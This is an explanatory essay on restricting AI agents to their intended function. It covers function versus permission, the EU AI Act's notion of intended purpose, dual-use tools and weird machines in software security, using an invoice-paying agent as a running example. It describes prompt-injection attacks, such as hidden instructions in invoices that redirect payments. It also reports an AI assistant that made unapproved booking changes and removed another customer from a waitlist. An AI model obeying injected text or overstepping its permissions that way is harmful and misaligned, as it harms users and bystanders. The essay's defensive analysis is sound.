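# Designing AI systems that do only what they are meant to do

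## Function, capability and permission

Capability restriction is the practice of designing an AI system so that it cannot, or cannot easily, do work outside its intended purpose. It is needed because most current systems are built on general-purpose models, which developers train once on very broad material and other companies then put to narrow uses. A model that answers customers' questions for a bank can also write poems and computer code. When engineers connect such a model to a mailbox or a payment service, the account it uses often also gives it more access than the job requires. Most methods for limiting what a model can do come from machine learning, while those for limiting what a program may access come from computer security.

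Suppose a company installs an AI agent to handle supplier invoices that arrive by email. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date from each invoice and compares them with the purchase order. If they match, it schedules a payment to the bank account that the company has on file. If they don't, it passes the invoice to a clerk. This is the agent's intended function, which a named party (here the finance director) had to define.

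The model inside the agent can do far more than this. Its capabilities include writing working code, drafting contracts, and writing a new email in a supplier's style after seeing a few examples. The agent's permissions are separate and depend on its credentials, meaning the passwords and access keys that its software presents to other systems. Whoever set the agent up reused the accounts department's logins because that was quick, so the agent can read all the company's mail and pay anyone.

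None of the three sets contains another. Suppose one supplier writes in a language that is scarce in the model's training data and posts its bills on a web portal. The company wants those bills paid, but the model misreads them and the agent has no login for the portal, so the task belongs to the function alone. Writing and running a program that collects competitors' prices is only a capability, because nobody asked for it and the agent has no means of running code. Pure permissions are harder to find, but processing voicemail is one. The company's phone system saves voicemail as sound files in the same mailboxes, and the mail login can open them, but nobody wants the agent to touch them and the model accepts only text and images.

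Most of the danger comes from actions that the model is able and permitted to take but that are not part of its function. An obvious example is paying a stranger's bank account, since the model can fill in the form and the bank login will allow the payment. The range of such actions can also grow without anyone intending it. If the company switches to a newer model that accepts sound, the model will be able to listen to the voicemail even though nobody has changed a login. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the software around a model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

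Permission to act is also weaker than a good reason to act. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, observes that an employee may be able and authorised to do something and still hold back because it would be wrong in the circumstances. Firms rely on that restraint when they give staff wide access, and they reinforce it with supervision and the prospect of dismissal. An agent has no job to lose, so a login that was tolerable for a clerk to hold carries a different risk when software uses it. Shajari adds that an agent can keep its permissions after the grounds for trusting it have disappeared. For example, a trading agent that passed its tests under calm market assumptions keeps its credentials when the market breaks down.

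### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes which token, or fragment of text, is likely to come next. It consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. During pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

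*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why learning to predict text produces broad skills. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of multiplication, and to continue a variety of chess games, it needs the rules. Much text also records people talking, so predicting a forum thread well requires representing what the participants want and how they write. The invoice agent's ability to imitate a supplier comes from learning to predict text, so nobody had to add it as a feature.

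Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a particular use by training it further on a smaller body of chosen material. Developers show the model example answers, or reward the outputs they prefer, until it behaves as a helpful assistant and declines certain requests. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one character out of the many that the pretrained model can simulate, rather than removing whatever the assistant does not need, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Part of their evidence is that methods developed on a pretrained model for breaking its internal activity into recognisable features typically still work on the fine-tuned version. This evidence concerns the model's internal concepts and does not directly test which skills survive, but it gives a designer little reason to assume that a fine-tuned bookkeeping assistant has lost the ability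 to write a fraudulent letter.

A model by itself only produces output such as text. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent briefly: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is a function that the model can call, such as one that fetches a message or submits a payment. In the invoice agent, the surrounding software sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model returns text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as an amount and an account number. The software then runs that function with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the record, and sends the record back for the next step. The loop ends when the task is complete or the agent needs a person.

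Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment it runs in, and the "harness", or the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Its example is an agent that files travel receipts. Without tools, the agent could read a receipt but not submit it. By this account, an attacker can still exploit a well-trained model through a tool that permits too much.

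Such an attack usually relies on prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. At each step, the model receives a record that mixes the company's instructions with text from outsiders. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. Databases suffered for years from a similar attack, which engineers learned to prevent by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever completely fix this vulnerability, and urges designers to limit the damage that a misled system can do.

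The invoice agent is easy to attack. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a genuine-looking bill with a hidden instruction that makes a financial assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. In the experiments for *Render Before Reading* (2026), plain invoices with a malicious request attached still worked in some tests of recent models.

### From capability to behaviour

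Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked out a vocabulary for this in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024). They trace a system's effects on the world back to their causes. Effects come from behaviour, which is what the system does and the context in which it does it. Behaviour depends on the system's absolute capabilities (everything it could do in any possible surroundings), its propensities (its tendencies to do one thing over another) and its available affordances (the resources and opportunities its surroundings give it to influence the world). The earlier causes are the training process, the data and computing power that went into it, and people's decisions about training and deployment. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, affordances determine which capabilities a system has the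 opportunity to express.

A chatbot that sits on a disk and never runs keeps its absolute capabilities and can do nothing with them. To describe cases in between, the framework adds two narrower notions. Contextual capabilities are what a system can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities include those, plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. By these definitions the sets nest:

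contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

A list of permissions can understate what an agent is capable of. Suppose the invoice agent has no login for the register that stores suppliers' bank details, but it can read all email, including the password-reset links the register sends. If it also has a tool that opens links, it could use one to get into the register and change a supplier's bank details. Changing those details is then one of its reachable capabilities, though not one of its contextual capabilities.

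"Affordance" is a broader term than "permission" because it also covers the number of people who use a system, the interfaces it works through and the filters on its output. The intended function is a standard for judging behaviour. It affects what the agent does only to the extent that somebody builds it into the agent's training or surroundings.

Capabilities and propensities are easy to confuse, since an observer sees only behaviour. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats both as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass, which is a fact about what would happen if something struck it. The quantity of interest is p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. A capability shows in how this probability changes as the task gets harder, and a propensity in how it changes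 with the incentives. A score of 98 per cent on a fixed set of clean invoices would measure neither, because the test varies neither difficulty nor incentives. To measure how well the agent reads invoices, a tester would blur the scans and add line items until errors appeared. To measure its propensity to pay without a purchase order, the tester would keep the invoice equally legible and vary the pressure, for instance by having the sender claim to be the chief executive.

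*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* points out that observed behaviour can prove that a system has a capability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. Refusals are especially poor evidence that a capability is absent. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, usually declined to produce offensive material but produced it when users found a wording that got round its training. The model had a propensity to refuse, but it still had the capability. Latent capabilities, which a system has but which fall outside its intended function, therefore often go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

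A designer can act on this chain inside the model or around it. Changing the training data or the fine-tuning alters the model's absolute capabilities or propensities, and the change is copied along with the weights. Around the model, the designer can withhold tools, restrict logins, filter outputs or require a person's approval. These measures leave the absolute capabilities as they were but limit what the system can do with them. A company that rents its model can take these measures by itself, but they protect only as long as someone controls the model's surroundings, because anyone who steals or downloads the weights can supply whatever affordances they like.

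Capability and permission are not fully separate. Sharkey and colleagues count the prompt, and any database from which the system retrieves text, as parts of the system, because they change what it can do without changing the weights. A model with no hacking skill may gain some from a manual in its prompt. Similarly, the invoice agent's mail login is a permission, but it also adds capability, because the model can learn from years of correspondence how a particular supplier writes.

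### Lack of skill, misapplied skill and excess access

Suppose the invoice agent has paid the wrong amount, or the wrong party. The remedy depends on which of three things went wrong.

The agent may have lacked the skill to read German number formats, and so took "1.250" on a supplier's bill to mean €1.25 instead of €1,250. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of general-purpose models "jagged" because they do well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. More training or a better model may fix the error, but would also give the agent more capabilities it does not need.

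An AI system may also have the skill a task needs but misapply it. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, classed the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. An invoice agent told to leave no bill overdue could do the same by editing the due dates. A more skilful model would not help here and might find more such shortcuts. It would help to change the model's propensities, the wording of the goal, or which steps need a person's consent.

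The third possibility is access that the agent should never have had. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in other countries, includes a scenario close to the invoice case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The scenario is hypothetical, but the agencies judged the risk serious enough to advise against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access.

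An AI system can end up with more access than it needs in several ways. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit project on software security, gives the example of an assistant whose only job is to read a user's mail. Its developer chose an add-on that can also send messages, so a malicious email can make the assistant forward private information to an attacker. An add-on that cannot send messages or a login that allows only reading would prevent this. Requiring the user to press "send" would give them a chance to catch it. OWASP (2026) ranks excessive agency third in that year's list of risks. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, called it the risk on which expert judgement and incident data agree most clearly.

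Real cases often mix these failures. The gym assistant misapplied its skill, and the booking system evidently accepted changes that it should have rejected. In the case of the invoice with the hidden instruction, the model competently reads the bill and fills in the payment form, but on the attacker's behalf. If David C is right, no amount of training will fully rule that out. However, the money reaches the attacker only because the bank login accepts accounts that nobody at the company has approved, and the company can change that without changing the model.

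## Who decides what an AI system is for

At least three parties could describe what the invoice agent is for. The finance director wrote that it should check bills and schedule payments. The company that trained the underlying model sells that model as an assistant for almost any office work. The clerks may have found that the agent also writes good payment reminders and come to rely on it for them. Whether writing reminders is part of the agent's job depends on whose description counts.

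Philosophers have argued about the same problem for ordinary objects and for organs of the body. In *Theories of Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas sort the theories into three basic types, which trace a thing's function to somebody's intentions, to its causal role in a larger system, or to an evolutionary history. Their own theory starts from the plans people follow when they use things.

### Where an artefact's function comes from

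On the simplest view, a screwdriver is for turning screws because that is what its designer meant it to do. *Doing Things with Things*, a book on everyday objects, observes that such theories rely on designers' intentions, although users often find their own purposes, such as removing staples with a screwdriver. The view also fits language models poorly, because nobody designed most of their skills.

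*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines function without referring to intentions, because scientists also speak of functions in hearts and brains, which nobody designed. It says that x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of what s can do, if x is able to φ in s and A correctly explains what s can do partly by citing that ability. A worker on an assembly line can do many things, and the worker's function is whichever of them explains how the line makes its product. A heart both pumps and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps explain how blood carries oxygen round the body. Regular use can also give a thing a function. If someone always sharpens knives on a certain stone, sharpening knives is the stone's function, though nobody made the stone.

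It follows from this definition that a thing cannot have a function it is unable to perform. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, thinks this misses what is most important about purposes, which is that they can fail. A can opener that will not open any can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Millikan therefore looks to history. Roughly, an item has F as its "proper function" in either of two cases:

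- The item is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did.
- The item is the product of something that itself has the function of bringing F about, and that normally does so by producing such items.

The second case covers new inventions, since Millikan holds that a person's intentions have functions too. Millikan also accepts the theory's odd consequence that if chance produced a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have the wrong history.

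Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, make functions depend on a "use plan", a series of actions that someone takes to reach a goal and that includes handling an object. One such plan is making coffee by filling the pot with water and the filter with grounds. A person is justified in treating a capacity as an item's function, relative to a plan, if three conditions hold: they believe that the item has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it; they can justify those beliefs; and they have either passed the plan on to others or received it, along with the designer's assurance that it works. Designing then mainly means devising and communicating a plan, and proper use means following a plan that society recognises, usually because acknowledged designers produced it.

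### A screwdriver, a heart drug and a chatbot

Suppose a carpenter hits a screwdriver with a mallet to cut a recess for a hinge. For Cummins, the screwdriver functions as a chisel, provided it cuts. Under the other theories it remains a screwdriver, since its designer meant it for screws, factories copy the pattern because earlier ones turned screws, and no recognised plan for using it includes hitting it. Houkes and Vermaas say the same of a screwdriver used to open paint cans. The case is easy because everyone already knows what screwdrivers are normally used for.

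The function of a medicine is harder to settle. Doctors in the United States prescribe propranolol, a heart drug, for stage fright, an "off-label" use because the drug's approved label does not mention it. If the designer's intention decides the function, treating stage fright is not part of it. Under Millikan's test, the answer depends on why factories still make the tablets. If enough sales come from nervous musicians, calming them is part of the reason, and it could become a proper function without anyone deciding that it should. Under the use-plan theory, the doctor is also a designer, who has devised a plan with a dose and a time and given the patient reasons to trust it. Houkes and Vermaas make a similar point about aspirin, which is a painkiller in an occasional high dose and a blood thinner in a low daily dose. They reject any theory in which manufacture permanently settles an object's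 function, because the tablets for both uses can be identical.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and the model inside it has enough legal knowledge to answer. If the designer's intention decides what the chatbot is for, it has two purposes, because it has two designers. The developer meant the model to help with nearly anything, while the bank meant the chatbot to discuss accounts. In Cummins's theory, the chatbot's function depends on which larger system we consider. The legal answer contributes nothing to the bank's customer service, but the chatbot functions as a legal adviser in the customer's effort to recover her money. The theory gives a fair description of what happens, but it doesn't settle whether the bank should allow such answers. Cummins mentions complex computers among the things whose real and intended functions are likely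 to differ.

Millikan's theory also gives the model and the chatbot as a whole different sources of function. The developer kept and copied this model because it, or earlier versions, answered many kinds of questions well, probably including legal ones, so giving legal advice is arguably one of the model's proper functions. The chatbot as a whole is a product of the bank's intentions and gets its function from them. The use-plan theory accounts for the chatbot most easily, since the bank has told customers what to use it for and did not include tenancy law. The theory works less well for the model alone. Houkes and Vermaas concede that devices with ever more features, such as mobile phones, either belong to many definite plans or don't clearly belong to any.

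Millikan (2021) thinks it is pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of function, and better to ask which notion is useful for what. The use-plan theory is the most useful for deciding what an AI system should be unable to do, because it treats the system's function as something that a known party has communicated and others can check. Adapted to this purpose, the theory gives this definition: a system x has the intended function φ in a setting c, according to a party a, if a has told the people who run or use x in c to rely on it for φ, and a has good reason to believe that x can do φ.

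The belief may be false, which preserves Millikan's point about failure. An invoice agent that misreads German bills is still an invoice reader, but a defective one. The definition also allows two identical copies of a model to have different functions, one at a bank and the other at a law firm, so nobody can find a model's function by inspecting its weights. The definition does not determine which party prevails when two disagree. The company's hierarchy settles disagreements between clerks and a finance director, and contracts and law settle those between companies.

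### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the provider decides what an AI system is for. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". This includes the context and conditions of use the provider specifies in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The rule is close to the use-plan theory, since a purpose the provider kept private would not count.

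Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Such misuse need not involve bad intent, as the question about the landlord shows. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of this misuse as well as those of the intended use, however narrowly they describe the product.

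Under the Act, a system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk and therefore subject to the heaviest duties. A system can qualify as high-risk through a list of uses, which includes several in employment. Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the invoice company bought its agent from a supplier and later used the agent's records to rate how well each clerk performs. Even if the software stayed the same, the company could then have to assess risks, write technical documentation and register the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives sifting CVs and managing performance as examples of purposes that can turn a user of general tools into a provider.

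Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. The definition does not mention any purpose. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

When an AI system has many possible uses, it is unclear who sets its purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user does, by choosing the specific use, and may therefore take on a provider's duties. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, which refers only to the provider's intentions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place more of the burden on the provider. If a provider's materials present a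 system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where its capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the marketing promotes.

The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

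The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act but did not change these definitions or the basic rule of Article 25. It clarified that after a change of purpose, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but must give the new provider documentation, technical access and information about known failures. A provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, so a written statement of function has legal value to the company that makes it.

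The amendment can also make providers answerable for capabilities they never advertised. It bans the supply of AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make this a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. The preamble says companies may still develop the underlying technical ability to generate images.

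This ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and the Act's definitions have applied since February 2025. Most of the high-risk rules will apply later. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by laws on particular products. Article 25 is among the rules the amendment postponed, so the company that starts rating its clerks today does not yet have a provider's duties.

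### Intended use in American device law

United States law has long dealt with products whose users ignore their intended purpose. The intended use of a medical device depends on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling (21 CFR 801.4). Regulators can infer this intent from what the company says, the device's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A manufacturer that labels a device for one use but promotes it for another cannot rely on the label to establish the intended use.

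Since 2021 the rule has also stated that a company does not intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors use its approved device that way. Federal law lets doctors prescribe a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate doctor-patient relationship, and doing so does not make the doctor the manufacturer. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, by contrast, a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can take on the duties of the firm that built it.

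American law can let doctors depart from the label case by case because they hold licences, examine the patient and can be sued for negligence. No comparable professional oversees what a chatbot tells the customer with a tenancy dispute. This seems a good reason for the European approach, which makes whoever changes a system's purpose responsible for the result. But that approach covers only changes that make the system high-risk. Advising a customer about a deposit probably doesn't, since the Act's entry on the administration of justice concerns AI that assists courts and similar bodies, so the bank has to decide for itself whether its chatbot should answer.

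### Why the restriction belongs to the deployment

These definitions support an argument about where to restrict an AI system:

1. To restrict a system to its function, somebody must first have stated what the function is.
2. A general-purpose model has no single function.
3. A deployment of the model, or a particular task given to it, can have one.
4. So anyone who wants to restrict a general-purpose model to its function must do so for each deployment or task.

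The first premise holds because "more than it needs" is a comparison with what the system's function requires. Access to the company's whole mailbox is excessive for a system that reads invoices but normal for one that archives mail. Some restrictions, however, don't depend on what the system is for. A developer may want no customer to get help making a biological weapon, and can justify that by the harm alone. The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent has the same kind of justification. Under this argument, the developer still decides such restrictions, although they are hard to define where the same knowledge also has good uses.

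A critic could object to the second premise that developers publish what their models are for. They issue usage policies, which are rules for customers, and specifications of how a model should behave. Some of these rules are quite precise, such as the one in OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies that forbade customers to use its services for tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. If the bank's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, that rule would apply to the customer's question whatever the bank had written.

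The objection is right that a policy sets an outer limit on a deployment, which the bank can only narrow. But a list of forbidden uses still leaves a wide range of permitted ones. OpenAI allows its models to write limericks and debug code, for example, but the bank has no reason to offer either. Specifications also contain positive aims, such as being helpful to the user, but these are so broad that few actions would exceed them. Paying an unfamiliar supplier is helpful if the bill is genuine, and only the company's own records can show whether it is.

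The developers' documents also leave it to others to narrow what a model is for. Anthropic's constitution, its published statement of how Claude should behave, lets the businesses that build on Claude restrict it to their core use, and OpenAI's Model Spec lets developers restrict what its models do within OpenAI's own rules. The second premise therefore needs a small correction. A general-purpose model has an outer limit on its use, but its function is too broad for a designer to work out from it which tools and logins to withhold.

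The third premise is the weakest, because a deployer can be as vague as a developer. A company that installs an assistant "to help staff with their work" has said almost nothing about what the assistant should be unable to do. In that case, the assistant's function has to come from the individual request. If an employee asks it to summarise a contract and later to book a train, it needs the company's credit card only while it is buying the ticket.

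## Dual-use tools and tools made to run in ways no one designed

Even when a tool's purpose is stated exactly, people can use it for other things in two ways. A burglar who levers open a window with a screwdriver relies on the same stiff shaft that turns screws. A thief who opens a hotel safe by typing more digits than its programmers expected relies on a mistake in the software. Making the safe do only its job would stop the thief, because accepting extra digits was never part of that job. The burglar is harder to stop, because a shaft that bent too easily to lever open a window would also be useless for turning screws.

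### Harm from a tool's normal function

Knowledge or a function is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) trace the concern to nuclear energy and atomic weapons in the 1950s, followed by biology in the 1970s. Governments first tried to contain civilian technologies that had military uses, mainly through export controls, and the European Union still keeps a common list of controlled items. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, attention has since moved from technologies to research, as in an influential 2004 American policy report.

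Scientists face what Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, call the dual-use dilemma. A discovery that advances medicine might also help somebody develop a biological weapon, so researchers with good intentions should sometimes avoid a project altogether. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) argues that the concept is valuable because it shifts attention from what researchers intend to how they manage the risk.

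Almost anything can hurt someone, so a useful definition of dual use has to leave most things out. In *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, Forge (2009) counts an item as dual use if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. Whether an item qualifies varies with time and place. Scissors are dual use for an airline passenger between the security check and the baggage hall, but not at home. Australia regulates ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because of concerns about bombs, but Forge sees no point in classifying items that are sold everywhere and impossible to control.

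On this view, nobody can tell whether an AI capability is dual use by examining the model alone, because that also depends on who is likely to misuse it. Forge considers only weapons, but a bank or an accounts department has more reason to worry about fraud.

Knives show how far design can narrow a tool's uses. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, point out that a surgeon's scalpel differs in shape and size from a hunter's sheath knife because the two have different uses. These differences make the scalpel poor for clearing a path through a forest and the hunting knife poor for removing a tumour. But both jobs require an edge that cuts flesh, so either knife can wound a person.

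Societies therefore control knives largely through rules about people and places. Many governments restrict carrying switchblades in public, and airports keep almost all knives out of the cabin. Surgeons need a licence, and hospitals count the instruments after an operation so that none is left inside the patient. These rules work reasonably well because a knife is in only one place at a time.

The knowledge that research produces is harder to contain. A University of Alberta team funded by Tonix Pharmaceuticals reconstructed the horsepox virus as a possible step towards a better smallpox vaccine. Imperiale (2018), in *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, introduced a debate about whether they should have done so, given the fear that somebody might release smallpox on a largely unvaccinated population. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, objected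 that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker. If Koblentz is right, the dilemma was smaller than it seemed, because the work had little benefit to weigh against the risk.

Researchers can also discover a harmful use by accident. Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, recall a 2001 Australian pest-control experiment in which a virus modified to make mice infertile killed them, even those that had been vaccinated. The team then had to decide how much to publish. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, a philosophy paper, defines the problem as a choice about whether to create or spread knowledge, so journal editors face it as well as laboratories.

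### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for new drugs. Its software proposed molecules and penalised those it predicted would be toxic. When the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked the company to speak about misuse, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues made the software reward predicted toxicity instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software generated 40,000 molecules within hours; the team made none of them.

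*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, says that the study showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how much it would then produce, but did not establish that any of the molecules was toxic. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence specialist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. She therefore thought it could be premature to regulate such software. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher quoted in the same article, replied that a fast supply of candidates could still speed up a weapons project.

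Both may be right, since listing candidates is only one stage in making a weapon. How easily the software was reversed matters more to a designer than how many candidates it listed. Software that avoids toxic molecules has to predict which ones are toxic, and the same predictions can be used to find them. This dangerous capability was therefore part of the intended function, and removing it would have made the company's drug candidates less safe.

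The team recommended offering such models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. Ekins told Scientific American that the owner could then limit who uses the model, how many molecules each user generates and how toxic the results may be. The team also proposed checking some users' credentials before giving them access, setting up a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and training students better in ethics.

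Some developers have since built in safeguards. *HybridMolGen*, which presents a newer system for designing molecules, acknowledges the dual-use risk and describes mandatory toxicity filters. Its developers also promise to release trained copies of the model. Customers cannot remove a filter that runs on the developer's server, but someone who holds the model and its code can try to remove the filter, or reverse it as Urbina's team reversed their own penalty.

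### Intended machines and weird machines

Computer security has a precise account of what goes wrong in the hotel safe. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) starts from the machine a programmer would like to have, which by definition has no bugs and "does exactly what you want it to do, and nothing else." Dullien calls this the intended finite-state machine. It has a limited number of states, and each input either moves it from one state to another or leaves it where it is. The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes the computer imitate the intended machine.

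Suppose the safe is meant to have three states: Open, Setting and Locked. A guest shuts the door and presses "Set", which moves the safe from Open to Setting. Typing four digits then locks it, and typing the same digits again opens it. The program records the current state as a number in one cell of memory.

| Intended state | Number in memory | What four digits do |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0 | Open the safe if they match the stored code |
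| Open | 1 | Nothing, until the guest presses "Set" |
| Setting | 2 | Become the new code and lock the safe |

The cell can hold any number from 0 to 255. The program tests whether the number is 0 or 1 and otherwise treats the safe as being in Setting, because the programmer expected 2 to be the only other value. The digits that a guest types go into four neighbouring cells, and the programmer forgot to make the keypad stop after four digits.

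A thief types 12347 into the locked safe. The first four digits fill their cells, and the 7 spills into the cell that records the state. Because the state is now neither 0 nor 1, the program stores 1234 as the new code and sets the state back to Locked. The thief then types 1234, and the safe opens. The computer carried out only instructions that the programmer had written.

Dullien sorts all the conditions that the computer can be in, Q, into three sets with no overlap:

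Q = Q(sane) ∪ Q(transitory) ∪ Q(weird)

A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs on the way from one sane state to another, and the computer will complete the step no matter what anyone types. For example, the safe is in a transitory state when the program has copied two of the four digits of a new code. Every other state is a weird state, such as the locked safe with a 7 in its state cell.

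A weird machine is the computing device that appears when a program applies its normal steps to a weird state, meaning one the designer did not plan. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk. Whoever supplies the input to a weird machine chooses which steps run, and is in effect programming a computer that nobody designed. Dullien says in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that, for all software, "sending input is the same thing as programming." This is harmless as long as every input leads to a state the designer planned.

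The same paper shows that two programs with the same purpose can differ greatly in what an attacker can do with them. Both programs store up to 5,000 password-secret pairs and release a secret only to someone who enters its password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so after n inputs an attacker should have at most an n/2³² chance of obtaining a particular secret. Dullien then lets the attacker flip a single bit of memory, once.

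One of the programs keeps its records in a linked list, in which each record contains the memory address of the next. A flipped bit in one address makes the program start reading a record one cell too late, so it treats a secret the attacker stored earlier as a password. When the attacker enters that secret, the program deletes the misread record and, in doing so, overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then enters that number to get the victim's secret.

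The other program keeps the pairs in a plain row and searches it from the beginning each time. Dullien proves that flipping a bit in this program gives the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra ordinary inputs would, a negligible gain when there are more than four billion possible passwords. The slower, simpler program is therefore safer, but a statement of function would not distinguish the two, because they do the same job when nothing goes wrong.

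Dullien therefore separates correctness from resistance to exploitation. No sequence of inputs can put a provably correct program into a weird state, though a hardware fault still might. If a program is unexploitable by a given attacker, any weird state the attacker can cause leads back to a harmless one. For the same reason, Dullien prefers defences that detect many kinds of corruption and stop the program over defences that block one known method of attack.

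### Inputs simple enough to check

A designer can also try to keep crafted inputs out altogether. Researchers in language-theoretic security treat the inputs a program should accept as a language with a grammar. According to a Dartmouth synopsis of the approach, every component that handles input contains a recogniser for such a language, even if its programmers didn't think of it that way. If they never defined the language and scattered the checks through the rest of the code, the component probably contains weird machines. The researchers advise defining the language explicitly and keeping it simple enough for the program to check each input completely.

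A language is "simple enough" if it is regular or context-free. A checker with a fixed amount of memory can recognise a regular language by reading from start to finish. "Exactly four digits, then Enter" is regular, and a checker for it would have rejected the thief's fifth digit. A context-free language also allows nesting, like brackets inside brackets, so its checker needs a stack, a memory that gives access only to the most recent item. Designers should stay within these two classes because programmers can generate the checkers automatically and are most likely to get them right.

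With richer languages, a complete check may be impossible. If the valid inputs can express any computation, no checker can always tell them from invalid ones. This is related to the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no general method can solve it. The synopsis also warns against a check that works for only most inputs: "There is no 80/20 engineering solution to the Halting Problem." An attacker chooses the input and will look for one that the check misses.

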